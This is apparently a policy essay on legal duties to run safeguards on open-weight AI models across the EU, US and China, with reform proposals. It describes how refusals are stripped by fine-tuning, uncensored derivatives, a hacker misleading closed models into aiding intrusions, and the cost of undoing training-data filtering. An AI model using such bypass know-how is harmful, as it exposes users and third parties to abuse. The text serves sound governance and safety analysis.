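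Enforcement is also split. Because different companies made the model and the app, the Commission supervises A as the model's developer, while a national authority supervises D. An investigation into why the user got that answer could need both regulators and records from C.

### The ban that comes closest to requiring a runtime safeguard

The AI Act is much stricter if D's app edits photographs and someone uses it to turn a picture of a classmate into a realistic nude. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

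A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if three conditions hold together:

- the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material;
- getting it to do so does not require significant technical modification;
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to reliably prevent this and correct misuse.

The European Parliament and Council list examples of suitable measures, including data cleaning, refusal training, runtime guardrails on prompts, content filters and abuse detection. D can choose among them, but it can't change the weights of the model it rents from C. If that model readily produces nudes of real people, D needs some kind of runtime filter in practice. Without one, D risks the AI Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, even though B or C could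 have supplied a filter. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

The ban's implications for A and B are less clear. It covers AI systems, and a file of weights is not usually a complete system. Weights released with a program for making pictures, as Stable Diffusion's were, could qualify as one. The lawmakers clearly had such cases in mind, because they say corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, "such as open-source releases".

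An optional filter like Stable Diffusion's safety checker would probably not be enough by itself. Safeguards must account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification, and changing one setting in a public program is hardly significant. A developer would have a better argument that its safeguards are sufficient if it removed sexual images from the training data, as Stability AI did for version 2.0, because someone would have to retrain the model to undo that.

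Before the ban became law, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly accommodates this view by requiring measures that are "reasonable" for the system in question. How much it protects providers will depend on how authorities interpret "reasonable", and they have little guidance so far. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new bans.

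A company that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make the prohibited material. It doesn't have to add a filter that the provider left out. A person who runs a model at home for private purposes has no duties as a deployer, under a provision reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's (2026) marked-up copy of the amended Act. The AI Act therefore doesn't require that person to run a safeguard, though making such a picture may still be a crime under national law.

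### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act mainly lets authorities punish companies. The injured user would seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data, but not embarrassment alone.

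The directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and the needs of its intended users. D sells a companion to people who may be lonely, so it can easily foresee that some of them will talk about suicide. The missing classifier is good evidence of a defect, since it was free and available and would have blocked the answer.

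D's one serious defence is that it could argue its app only gave bad information, and the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied the same idea to a newspaper under the older rules. A health column in the Austrian paper *Kronen Zeitung* had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper defective. The user would reply that D's software generated the answer, and that the software is defective because it has no check for a foreseeable emergency.

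## Liability and safety rules in the United States and China

In the companion app example, no general US federal AI law would have required the developer (A), the modifier who left out the classifier (B), the host (C) or the app builder (D) to run the classifier. The injured user could sue, and if the user lived in California, D would have some duties under state law. In China, D would have needed filters for prompts and answers in place before opening the app to the public.

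### Federal review of closed models

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary review of advanced AI models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber abilities. The order does not mention open weights, and its section on reviews does not authorise a mandatory licence to develop, publish or distribute a model.

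The administration finalised the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios that the framework covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open models after release (*Scoop*, 2026). Officials also told the industry that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

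According to Tech Brew, one possible reason for the exclusion is that a safety review achieves little if anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. This is a good argument against relying on a review of runtime safeguards, but a weaker one against reviewing the weights, because the developer can change what everyone will download only before release.

Another reason is that Chinese developers have little to gain from cooperating. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the exclusion also covers American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo, whose developers have more reason to stay on good terms with the government.

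The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This could deter some attackers, but it does not require anyone to run a safeguard.

A federal agency would have to find deployers before it could place duties on them. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

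### What California and New York require of developers

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. Neither law would apply to A's model, which took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, although the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk.

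For models above the threshold, publishing the weights counts as deployment. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. The developer must publish a report describing the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

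These are very large risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert help with a biological weapon. The plan must describe how the developer applies protections, but the law does not specify which ones. A developer could therefore rely on filtering its training data, or publish a classifier and explain why it considers this enough. A large developer that breaks its own plan breaks the law, so its promise to test a classifier before release would have some legal force, but a host that drops the classifier has made no such promise.

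Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. In California, they have 15 days from discovering an incident, and in New York, they have 72 hours from learning enough to believe that one has occurred. This works best for closed models, whose developers have logs. The developer of an open-weight model may learn about an incident from the news. Reportable incidents include "unauthorized" modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. If the licence allows modifications, removing a model's refusals may not count as unauthorised, although a resulting catastrophe would still be reportable under another part of the definition.

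Both laws largely leave out hosts, application builders and people who modify models. To count as a frontier developer, a person must have trained a frontier model and used, or intended to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. B's small fine-tune uses far less. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* confirms that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

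An earlier version of the New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model. The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped this wider definition, but one penalty clause still refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. A regulator might try to apply that clause to a host, but this would probably fail because only large frontier developers have a duty to file. Even if it succeeded, the host would only have to file a disclosure statement and would not have to run a safeguard.

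California also nearly regulated modified copies. The legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative of one if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 instead requires transparency. According to its findings, models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and more legislation may then be necessary. This could matter for open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by several months.

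### State laws on companion chatbots

D does have duties in California, because it runs a companion app. Since January 2026, the state's SB 243 has barred operators from offering a companion chatbot without maintaining a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A user who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts.

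These laws apply according to what the product does, not who trained the model or how much compute they used. D is therefore responsible even though it rents a modified open-weight model from C. Neither law specifically requires A's classifier, but D probably could not detect a user in crisis without checking messages in some way, and the classifier would be a cheap way to do that. The laws would not help someone who asked a coding assistant on the same host about suicide methods.

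### Court rulings on AI products

An injured user can also sue for negligence, which requires showing that a company failed to take reasonable care, or under product liability, which focuses on whether the product was defective. No American court appears to have ruled on whether an open-weight developer is liable after someone else removed the developer's safeguard. Existing cases mostly concern companies that ran their own chatbots.

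In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida rejected the company's motion to dismiss, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that the court distinguished the chatbot's design, including its default settings and lack of safeguards, from the content of individual messages.

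This helps a user who complains that an app had no classifier. But the court decided only that the case could proceed, assuming the allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the missing safeguards made the chatbot defective.

California courts may take a different view. In February 2026, the state court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", and product liability traditionally does not cover services. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google argued in May that chatbots' changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability. In a social media case, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, but the court would not extend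 product liability to their platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Negligence may therefore be the safer claim in California.

Free speech is another defence. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce, which would defeat most claims unless the output met the strict test for inciting violence. The *Garcia* court declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of the case. A claim about a missing classifier has a somewhat better chance of surviving this defence than one about the wording of an answer, because it concerns the product's design. But a classifier works by blocking words, so a court could treat the two claims as the same.

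### The developer's duty

A's liability is harder to predict than D's. The user must first show that A owed them a duty of care, even though A had no dealings with them and did not know about the app. The user could argue that publishing the weights was a deliberate act that created a foreseeable risk. A would reply that it released a general tool to the whole world, and that a duty to everyone a modified copy might harm would have no limit.

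The closest ruling concerns Google's role in Character.AI. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent the mother in *Garcia*, explains that the claim against Google survived because she alleged that Google knew about the chatbot's dangers and gave Character.AI significant assistance. A gave D no help beyond publishing the weights, so the ruling would be more useful against a developer that worked closely with an app builder to adapt the developer's model.

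If A did owe a duty, the court would ask whether it took reasonable care. A common way to think about this comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

When a precaution reduces the probability of harm without eliminating it, its cost is compared with the reduction in expected loss. In a hypothetical case, stronger safety training would cost A $2 million and reduce the chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 2%. The expected saving is $3 million, so A should have done the training. If hostile fine-tuning would soon undo much of the training's effect, so that the chance fell only to 4%, the expected saving would be $1 million and A could reasonably leave the training out.

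Publishing a second classifier would not have helped this user, because B would probably have left it out too. The user has to point to a precaution whose effect would have lasted in B's version, such as filtering the training data, or argue that A should not have released the weights at all. Research on how long protections in the weights last could become important evidence for either side.

### Foreseeability and the missing guard

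A would find it hard to claim that it couldn't foresee what B did. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that 32 technology companies and industry organisations, including Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) signed and published, the signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They use this to argue for better defences instead of bans, but a lawyer could quote it against any of them. Developers that did not sign would also find it hard to claim that they couldn't foresee such modifications, because there are thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face.

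But foreseeability may not be enough. Courts considered missing safety equipment in older cases about factory machines, and three decisions from New York's highest court are particularly relevant.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory bought a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate and cut a hole in the gate to suit its production. The machine injured a worker's hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a defect that the factory had created by substantially modifying the machine after the sale. A developer that released model weights would rely heavily on this case.

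The user would cite *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which concerned a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The court allowed that a manufacturer might be liable if it had purposely designed the product so that people could use it without the guard. A published weights that run without its classifier, so B did not have to modify them. If B had instead trained away the model's refusals, that would look more like cutting a hole in the gate.

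In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost part of his arm in a meat grinder after someone had removed its guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about the danger of removing a guard even when the modification rules out a claim for defective design. Failure to warn could be the user's best claim against A, though A could easily protect itself with a clear warning on the model's page. A recommended running its classifier with the model. A developer whose model card, like GLM-5.3's, recommends no runtime safeguards would be in a weaker position.

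Some courts outside New York are more willing to hold manufacturers responsible for foreseeable modifications. Courts would also have to decide whether free weights are a product. A would argue that it sold nothing and that the weights are only a component of D's app. The maker of a component is usually liable for the finished product only if the component itself was defective or the maker played a substantial part in building it into the product.

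### Proving that the safeguard would have helped

The user also has to show a greater than 50% chance that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. This is unusually simple in the example because A's classifier would have blocked the answer. In a real case, lawyers might rely on test results. A test in which the classifier caught 90% of similar requests would be good evidence. Activation capping cut harmful answers by roughly 50% to 60% in published tests, so the chance that it would have prevented the harm would be close to 50%.

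Blocking the answer might not have prevented the injury. The same AEI article notes that many factors influence suicides, so courts have to consider causation case by case. D would argue that the user could have found the information elsewhere. That argument would be weaker if the app had encouraged the user over many conversations than if it had answered one factual question.

D is the most likely to be liable, since it chose its users, marketed the app to them and could have added the classifier. C is less exposed, but its risk would rise if it knew about earlier incidents or had advertised safety controls that it did not run. A has a good defence based on B's modification, unless it failed to warn people or left out a protection that was easy to add and would have survived modification. Suing B would be pointless if B is an anonymous hobbyist. If A is in Beijing, the user may struggle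 to bring it before an American court or collect any money.

Lawsuits can still change what companies do. App builders who know about *Garcia*, or whose insurers do, have a reason to run a classifier. But this pressure depends on an injury that someone can trace to a company that can pay damages, so it has little effect on people who run their own copies of a model.

### Why developers rarely enforce licence terms

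A could have tried to prevent the problem by making use of its classifier a condition of the licence. Some licences already include similar terms. For example, Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits users from deliberately removing safety measures. Many uncensored models on Hugging Face are still derived from Llama models.

The first difficulty is that a developer may not own a copyright in the weights. American copyright protects works with human authors, but a training program sets the weights automatically, and courts have not settled whether weights qualify. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, which normally binds only people who accepted it. Someone who gets the files from a friend or an unofficial copy may never have accepted the licence.

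Copyright would help, but might not be enough. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a free software author could use copyright to enforce licence conditions, such as a requirement to credit the author. But another appeals court held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is a condition connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A duty to run a classifier beside a model is further from these rights than a duty to credit an author when distributing copies. A court might treat it as an ordinary promise and award damages only for breach of contract. A developer that gave its model away would have trouble showing that it lost money.

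A developer also has to discover the violation. It might notice a public derivative like B's, but it cannot see which classifier C runs. The defendant may also be anonymous or in another country.

No developer is publicly known to have sued anyone for removing or failing to run a safeguard on an open-weight model. Meta came closest in March 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices over the leaked weights of its first LLaMA model, but the dispute was about distribution, not safeguards. Developers have a commercial reason not to sue, because they publish weights to attract users and suing one would make others nervous. Licence terms have more influence over large hosts, which are easy to find and want good relations with developers.

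### China's rules for public services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, regulate anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They apply even if the provider did not train the model.

The provider is responsible for the content its service generates. When the provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting that content, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. If a user uses the service for illegal activities, the provider must act, for example by issuing a warning or suspending the account. The provider must also label generated images and video, and since September 2025 further rules have required visible labels on several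 kinds of content and hidden labels in file metadata. Labels help people recognise AI content but do not block harmful answers.

A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains what providers should check before filing. A national standard based on it followed in 2025.

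The 2024 document comes much closer than the American laws to specifying a runtime safeguard. A provider should check users' prompts with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal content. Its keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries. The provider also needs at least 500 test questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The service should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is meant to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is meant to answer. DeepSeek's keyword check and review model for R1 fit this pattern well.

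A provider that builds on another developer's model should use one that the developer has already filed. If D served the Chinese public, it therefore could not simply choose B's unfiled derivative. It would also have to check users' prompts whichever model it chose.

These filters may still miss dangers that worry safety researchers. The document lists 31 risks, which start with threats to state power and national unity and include discrimination, commercial violations and harm to people's health, but it does not list hacking. A service can meet the refusal targets by refusing questions about politics and discrimination and still help someone write an exploit.

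### Research, private use and open-source developers

The 2023 rules exempt companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption does not depend on the number of users, so a bank could run an unfiltered model for 50,000 employees without falling under these rules, while a public app with 200 users would have to comply.

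A person who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it only for their own use is not providing a service, so the duty to filter does not apply. Zhipu has to comply on its own public chatbot, but publishing weights is different from running a service, so these rules do not require it to ensure that every downloaded copy has a filter. The rules also do not apply to an American host that serves the model only to customers outside mainland China. Other Chinese laws, including those against hacking, still apply to what people do with a private copy.

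China also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. Version 2.0, published a year earlier, warned that flaws in an open foundation model can spread to products built on it. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. Its recommendations to open-source developers and communities become binding only if regulators put them into a regulation or mandatory standard, so it does not close the gap for private copies.

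### Who has to run a safeguard for whom

The table shows who has a specific duty to run some kind of runtime check on an open-weight model under the rules discussed here.

| Person using the model | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a general public chatbot | Nobody, though the operator may face a lawsuit | The service provider |
| Customer of a companion app | The operator in California and New York, for suicide and self-harm | The service provider |
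| Employee using an internal assistant | Nobody | Nobody |
| Person running a private copy | Nobody | Nobody |

China's rules therefore protect many more ordinary users, but they also block political content that an American deployer would have no reason to filter. The American companion laws cover fewer products but address the danger in the example directly. Someone planning an attack can avoid both countries' rules by running the weights privately, and a customer in mainland China may be able to avoid the local filter by using a host abroad.

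## Proposals for making safeguards reach more deployments

American and Chinese rules do not require any safeguards on private copies of open-weight models, and European law rarely does. The main proposals for changing this differ in who would have to act: makers of serving software, hosts, repositories, developers, chipmakers, or the organisations an attacker might target.

### What open weights offer

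A proposal can reduce misuse and still do more harm than good if it makes open models much harder to publish or use. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter also signed by Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, argues that open weights let organisations control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that competition lowers costs. Many signatories profit from open models, Nvidia by selling processors and Microsoft by hosting. But their point about data control holds for a hospital, which can keep patient records on its own machines instead of relying on a closed service's promise of privacy.

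Research on safeguards also depends on open weights. Lu and colleagues needed access to activations to develop capping, and Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are by studying open weights. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders check a developer's safety claims and adapt a model to languages the developer neglected. Open weights also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face's investigators when closed models refused to analyse their attack logs.

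Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports the opposing view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who considers increasingly capable open models harder to control because nobody can revoke or update released weights. Nvidia replied that misuse is not unique to open systems. The Hugging Face breach supports Nvidia's point, since OpenAI's closed models carried it out, but OpenAI could still restrict those models afterwards.

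Deployers can keep most of the benefits of open weights while running a safeguard on their own machines. For example, a hospital's records stay just as private if a classifier on the same server checks each of the model's answers. Rules that delay the release of weights, or that require someone else to read prompts, take away more of these benefits.

### Safeguards switched on by default

The mildest proposal is for developers to give deployers a working safeguard, such as Llama Guard, with instructions for using it. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which the non-profit later expanded to cover modifiers, hosts and application builders, recommends this approach. Application builders would then add filters suited to their own products.

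Each deployer would still have to install a safeguard. A stronger version of the proposal would involve the makers of serving software, to whom Partnership on AI gives no separate role. Ollama or llama.cpp could download a recommended classifier with the model and run it unless the operator turned it off.

In the invented example used earlier to measure protection, safeguards stopped about 41% of harmful requests, and only 10% of self-hosted use had adopted one. Suppose a default safeguard raised adoption to 70%, and half of that 70% kept it on. Safeguards would then stop about 51% of harmful requests, slightly more than if every host adopted the safeguard. But people who get a safeguard by default are probably less likely to keep it on than people who chose to install one. If only 30% of the adopters kept it on, safeguards would stop about 46%.

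The classifier would use some of self-hosters' memory and slow their systems somewhat. With parameters compressed to four bits each, a chat model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, and a classifier with 1 billion would add half a gigabyte. Most machines that can run the chat model have room for both, though a few might run out of memory. The developer would also have to maintain the classifier, and the makers of serving software would have to handle complaints about false alarms.

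A default safeguard in Ollama could fail if users moved to a version without it. Stable Diffusion's safety checker failed this way when people moved to an interface that left it off.

Users could also object to the default classifier's rules. One that follows DeepSeek's review standards would block some political content, while one built for an American children's app would frustrate crime writers. Serving software could reduce this problem by blocking only a few categories by default, such as self-harm instructions and sexual content involving children, and letting operators add others. Researchers would need a clear way to switch the filter off, because a hidden filter would distort their measurements.

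This is one of the easiest ways to reach ordinary self-hosters, most of whom will never read a paper about safeguards. It would barely affect determined misusers, who can change the setting.

### Model cards that tell deployers what to run

Deployers also need to know which safeguards a developer expects them to use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% of the cards had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% of the models had an acceptable use policy. Popular models were no better documented than others. Many cards warned that a model might produce harmful content but did not explain what the developer had tested or when the protections failed.

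Even well-funded developers can publish model cards with little detail. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found that the card for Thinking Machines' 975-billion-parameter model was much shorter than those American labs usually publish. The company described its safety tests in a separate statement two weeks later.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard card that records which other models influenced a model's training, how the developer trained it to behave, and how it responds to realistic misuse. It would be sensible for the card to also list the runtime safeguards active during testing. A host could then see, for example, that a low rate of harmful answers depended on a classifier that isn't in the weights.

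Filling in such a card takes a developer little work compared with training a model, but hobbyists may skip it. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that required disclosures often go unread and that developers tend to describe their own products favourably. They reply that most readers of model cards are technical people, and that repositories or outside auditors can check the claims. These answers are less reassuring for home users, who often download a compressed copy from someone else's page and never see the original card.

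Chae and colleagues suggest research on signed, machine-readable information that stays with a model through fine-tuning and redistribution. If this information named a recommended classifier, serving software could load that classifier automatically, even for a derivative model. Someone modifying the model could still delete the information, so this would mainly help with copies whose makers mean no harm.

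Another proposal would add use restrictions to a revised version of Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence. Partnership on AI warns that restrictive licences can push users toward less restricted models, which would reduce investment in the safest ones. A card has less of this problem because it informs deployers without limiting what they may do.

### Checks on customers by hosts

Adam Hadley, the head of Tech Against Terrorism, argues in CTC Sentinel (2026) that obligations should follow a model along its supply chain. Hadley considers hosts especially well placed to carry out "proportionate due diligence" on customers who run uncensored models at scale.

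A host might verify customers' identities, ask how they will use the model, and require security companies to show that they have permission to test a network. These checks provide information that prompts lack. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who attacked at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models that the work was authorised, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus nine. Both models were closed and had their developers' safeguards, so a host that relied only on a classifier might do no better.

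"At scale" is hard to define. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a customer could make 21 attempts a month and stay under a $1,000 limit. A request for bomb-making instructions uses almost no computing. Volume thresholds are better suited to catching automated fraud or a business that resells uncensored answers.

The cost would fall most heavily on small hosts. If staff and software for these checks cost $200,000 a year, they would take 20% of revenue at a host that earns $1 million and 0.02% at one that earns $1 billion. Limiting the duty to uncensored models would spare most small hosts, though a host that accepts customers' own weights would have to test whether those models still refuse harmful requests.

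Privacy is less of an obstacle to identity checks than to monitoring. A host can check a law firm's identity once and still promise never to store its prompts. Partnership on AI recommends that hosts also monitor how customers use the models and publish summary figures on violations. Customers who chose a host for its privacy would have more reason to object to the monitoring, even if the published figures identified nobody.

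A rule in one country might send customers elsewhere. Hadley worries about a service in a permissive country that offers a very capable uncensored model to anyone with an account. Customers don't currently have to look abroad, though. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a start-up launched an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026. The company still blocks self-harm text and child abuse material but advertises help with offensive hacking. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without regulation.

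An American duty to check customers' identities would remove a convenient option. Ordinary businesses would probably not move abroad to avoid the check, because they care about speed, contracts and where their data goes. Criminals would care much less about these things, so the duty might only make them find a foreign host and risk trusting it. Coordinated rules among the main hosting countries would do more, provided no large country stayed out.

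### What repositories could check

Repositories could act before anyone runs a model. Partnership on AI suggests a consistent process for handling complaints and, for some models, a review of the documentation before upload. But it notes that developers often publish many small revisions, and reviewing each one would slow them down. A repository that approves models in advance might also look more like a publisher than a neutral platform.

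Repositories could take a lighter approach by reviewing only widely downloaded models and labeling derivatives using the refusal tests suggested earlier. Requiring an account to download a model would deter some casual misuse, but one person could download the files and share them elsewhere. Repositories can protect much ordinary use because people tend to choose whatever is easiest to find, but they have much less influence over people willing to search.

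### Staged release

Other proposals concern whether to publish the weights at all. Tse and colleagues published a framework in November 2026 that sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from modified copies | Full weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further protections | Staged or restricted |
| Red | Risk is unacceptable | Suspended |

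The framework recommends treating the same ability as more dangerous in an open model than in a closed one, because the developer can't rely on runtime safeguards after release. For the same reason, the developer should judge what a skilled team could do with the weights after modifying them. By that standard, Zhipu, which co-wrote the framework, would have to consider an uncensored GLM-5.3 as well as the original.

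The framework has no formula for assigning a zone. Developers weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can cope. Weighing these factors allows for differences between models, but two developers with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue for shared standards because developers currently make these decisions alone. These standards would set stricter conditions for more capable models and might limit some weights to verified users.

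Thinking Machines describes how a developer could release a model in stages. The developer can begin with a monitored service for a few users, open it to the public, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports doing so. The fine-tuning stage lets customers adapt the model while the developer can still monitor use and cut off access. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. This stage would not suit a hospital that has to keep its records in the building.

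Each stage delays the developer and may send impatient users to a competitor. A stage can also fail if someone leaks the weights or the developer learns nothing from that stage. For ordinary users, the main benefit is that the developer might find a weakness while it can still change the weights for everyone. Staging delays determined misuse only until another developer releases an equally capable model.

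The letter's signatories warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. This is a serious objection to a national ban on releasing certain weights. If only the United States imposed one, attackers could use Chinese models, and American hospitals and researchers could no longer choose a domestic one. The objection is weaker against short delays that developers in several countries accept. Zhipu and Thinking Machines both endorse some form of staged release, which suggests that Chinese and American companies could agree.

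### Published tests of how well safeguards last

Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before release and to publish the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, Hadley thinks developers should limit or cancel the release.

Hadley wrote in July that no major open-weight release was known to have published such a test, but two releases have published similar ones. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI reported how gpt-oss performed after hostile fine-tuning. On 31 July, Thinking Machines published tests of versions of Inkling that it had trained to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what other open models give. Both tests measure what a model can do once its refusals are gone. Hadley also wants to know how hard the refusals are to remove, which Anthropic measured for GLM-5.3.

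Anthropic's experiment was cheap enough that cost is not a good reason for a large developer to skip the test. But a developer's own result may be too optimistic. Casper and colleagues report that creators of tamper-resistant models often claim their models can resist hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. Outside testers would give a more reliable answer, and they could report how hard the safeguards were to remove without publishing the method.

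Thinking Machines released Inkling partly because comparable models were already available. This reasoning makes sense for one release, but small increases in risk can add up over many. If each new model raises the success rate on a dangerous task by two percentage points, every developer can call its own contribution small, yet ten releases raise the rate by twenty points. To address this problem, Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

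A published test can protect people only indirectly, through what hosts and developers do with the result. It could show a host that a model needs a strong classifier, and adding one would help ordinary users. It would make determined misuse harder only if a bad result led the developer to change or withhold the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A protection inside the weights reaches every copy without any work by deployers. The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which built a multi-stage filter to remove text relevant to biological threats from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

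To see how long the protection lasted, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biothreat text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models strongly resisted this training, which accounts for the tenfold advantage over later defences mentioned earlier. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Resistance to so many steps is impressive, but the number of steps is a poor guide to how expensive an attack would be. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the largest attack takes about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need roughly nine hours and cost about $70 at Microsoft's rate. Finding enough suitable text may be harder than paying for the processor, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

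Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, looked for a stronger method than filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They removed medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which they call suppression. They measured how much text from PubMed, a database of medical research, a model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows the results for the largest size.

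| Protection | PubMed tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1.0× |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, far less than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts general medical writing, which it may learn to do long before it can answer difficult questions. Their models were also about a seventh the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. The gap shows how much a claim of durability depends on what counts as recovery.

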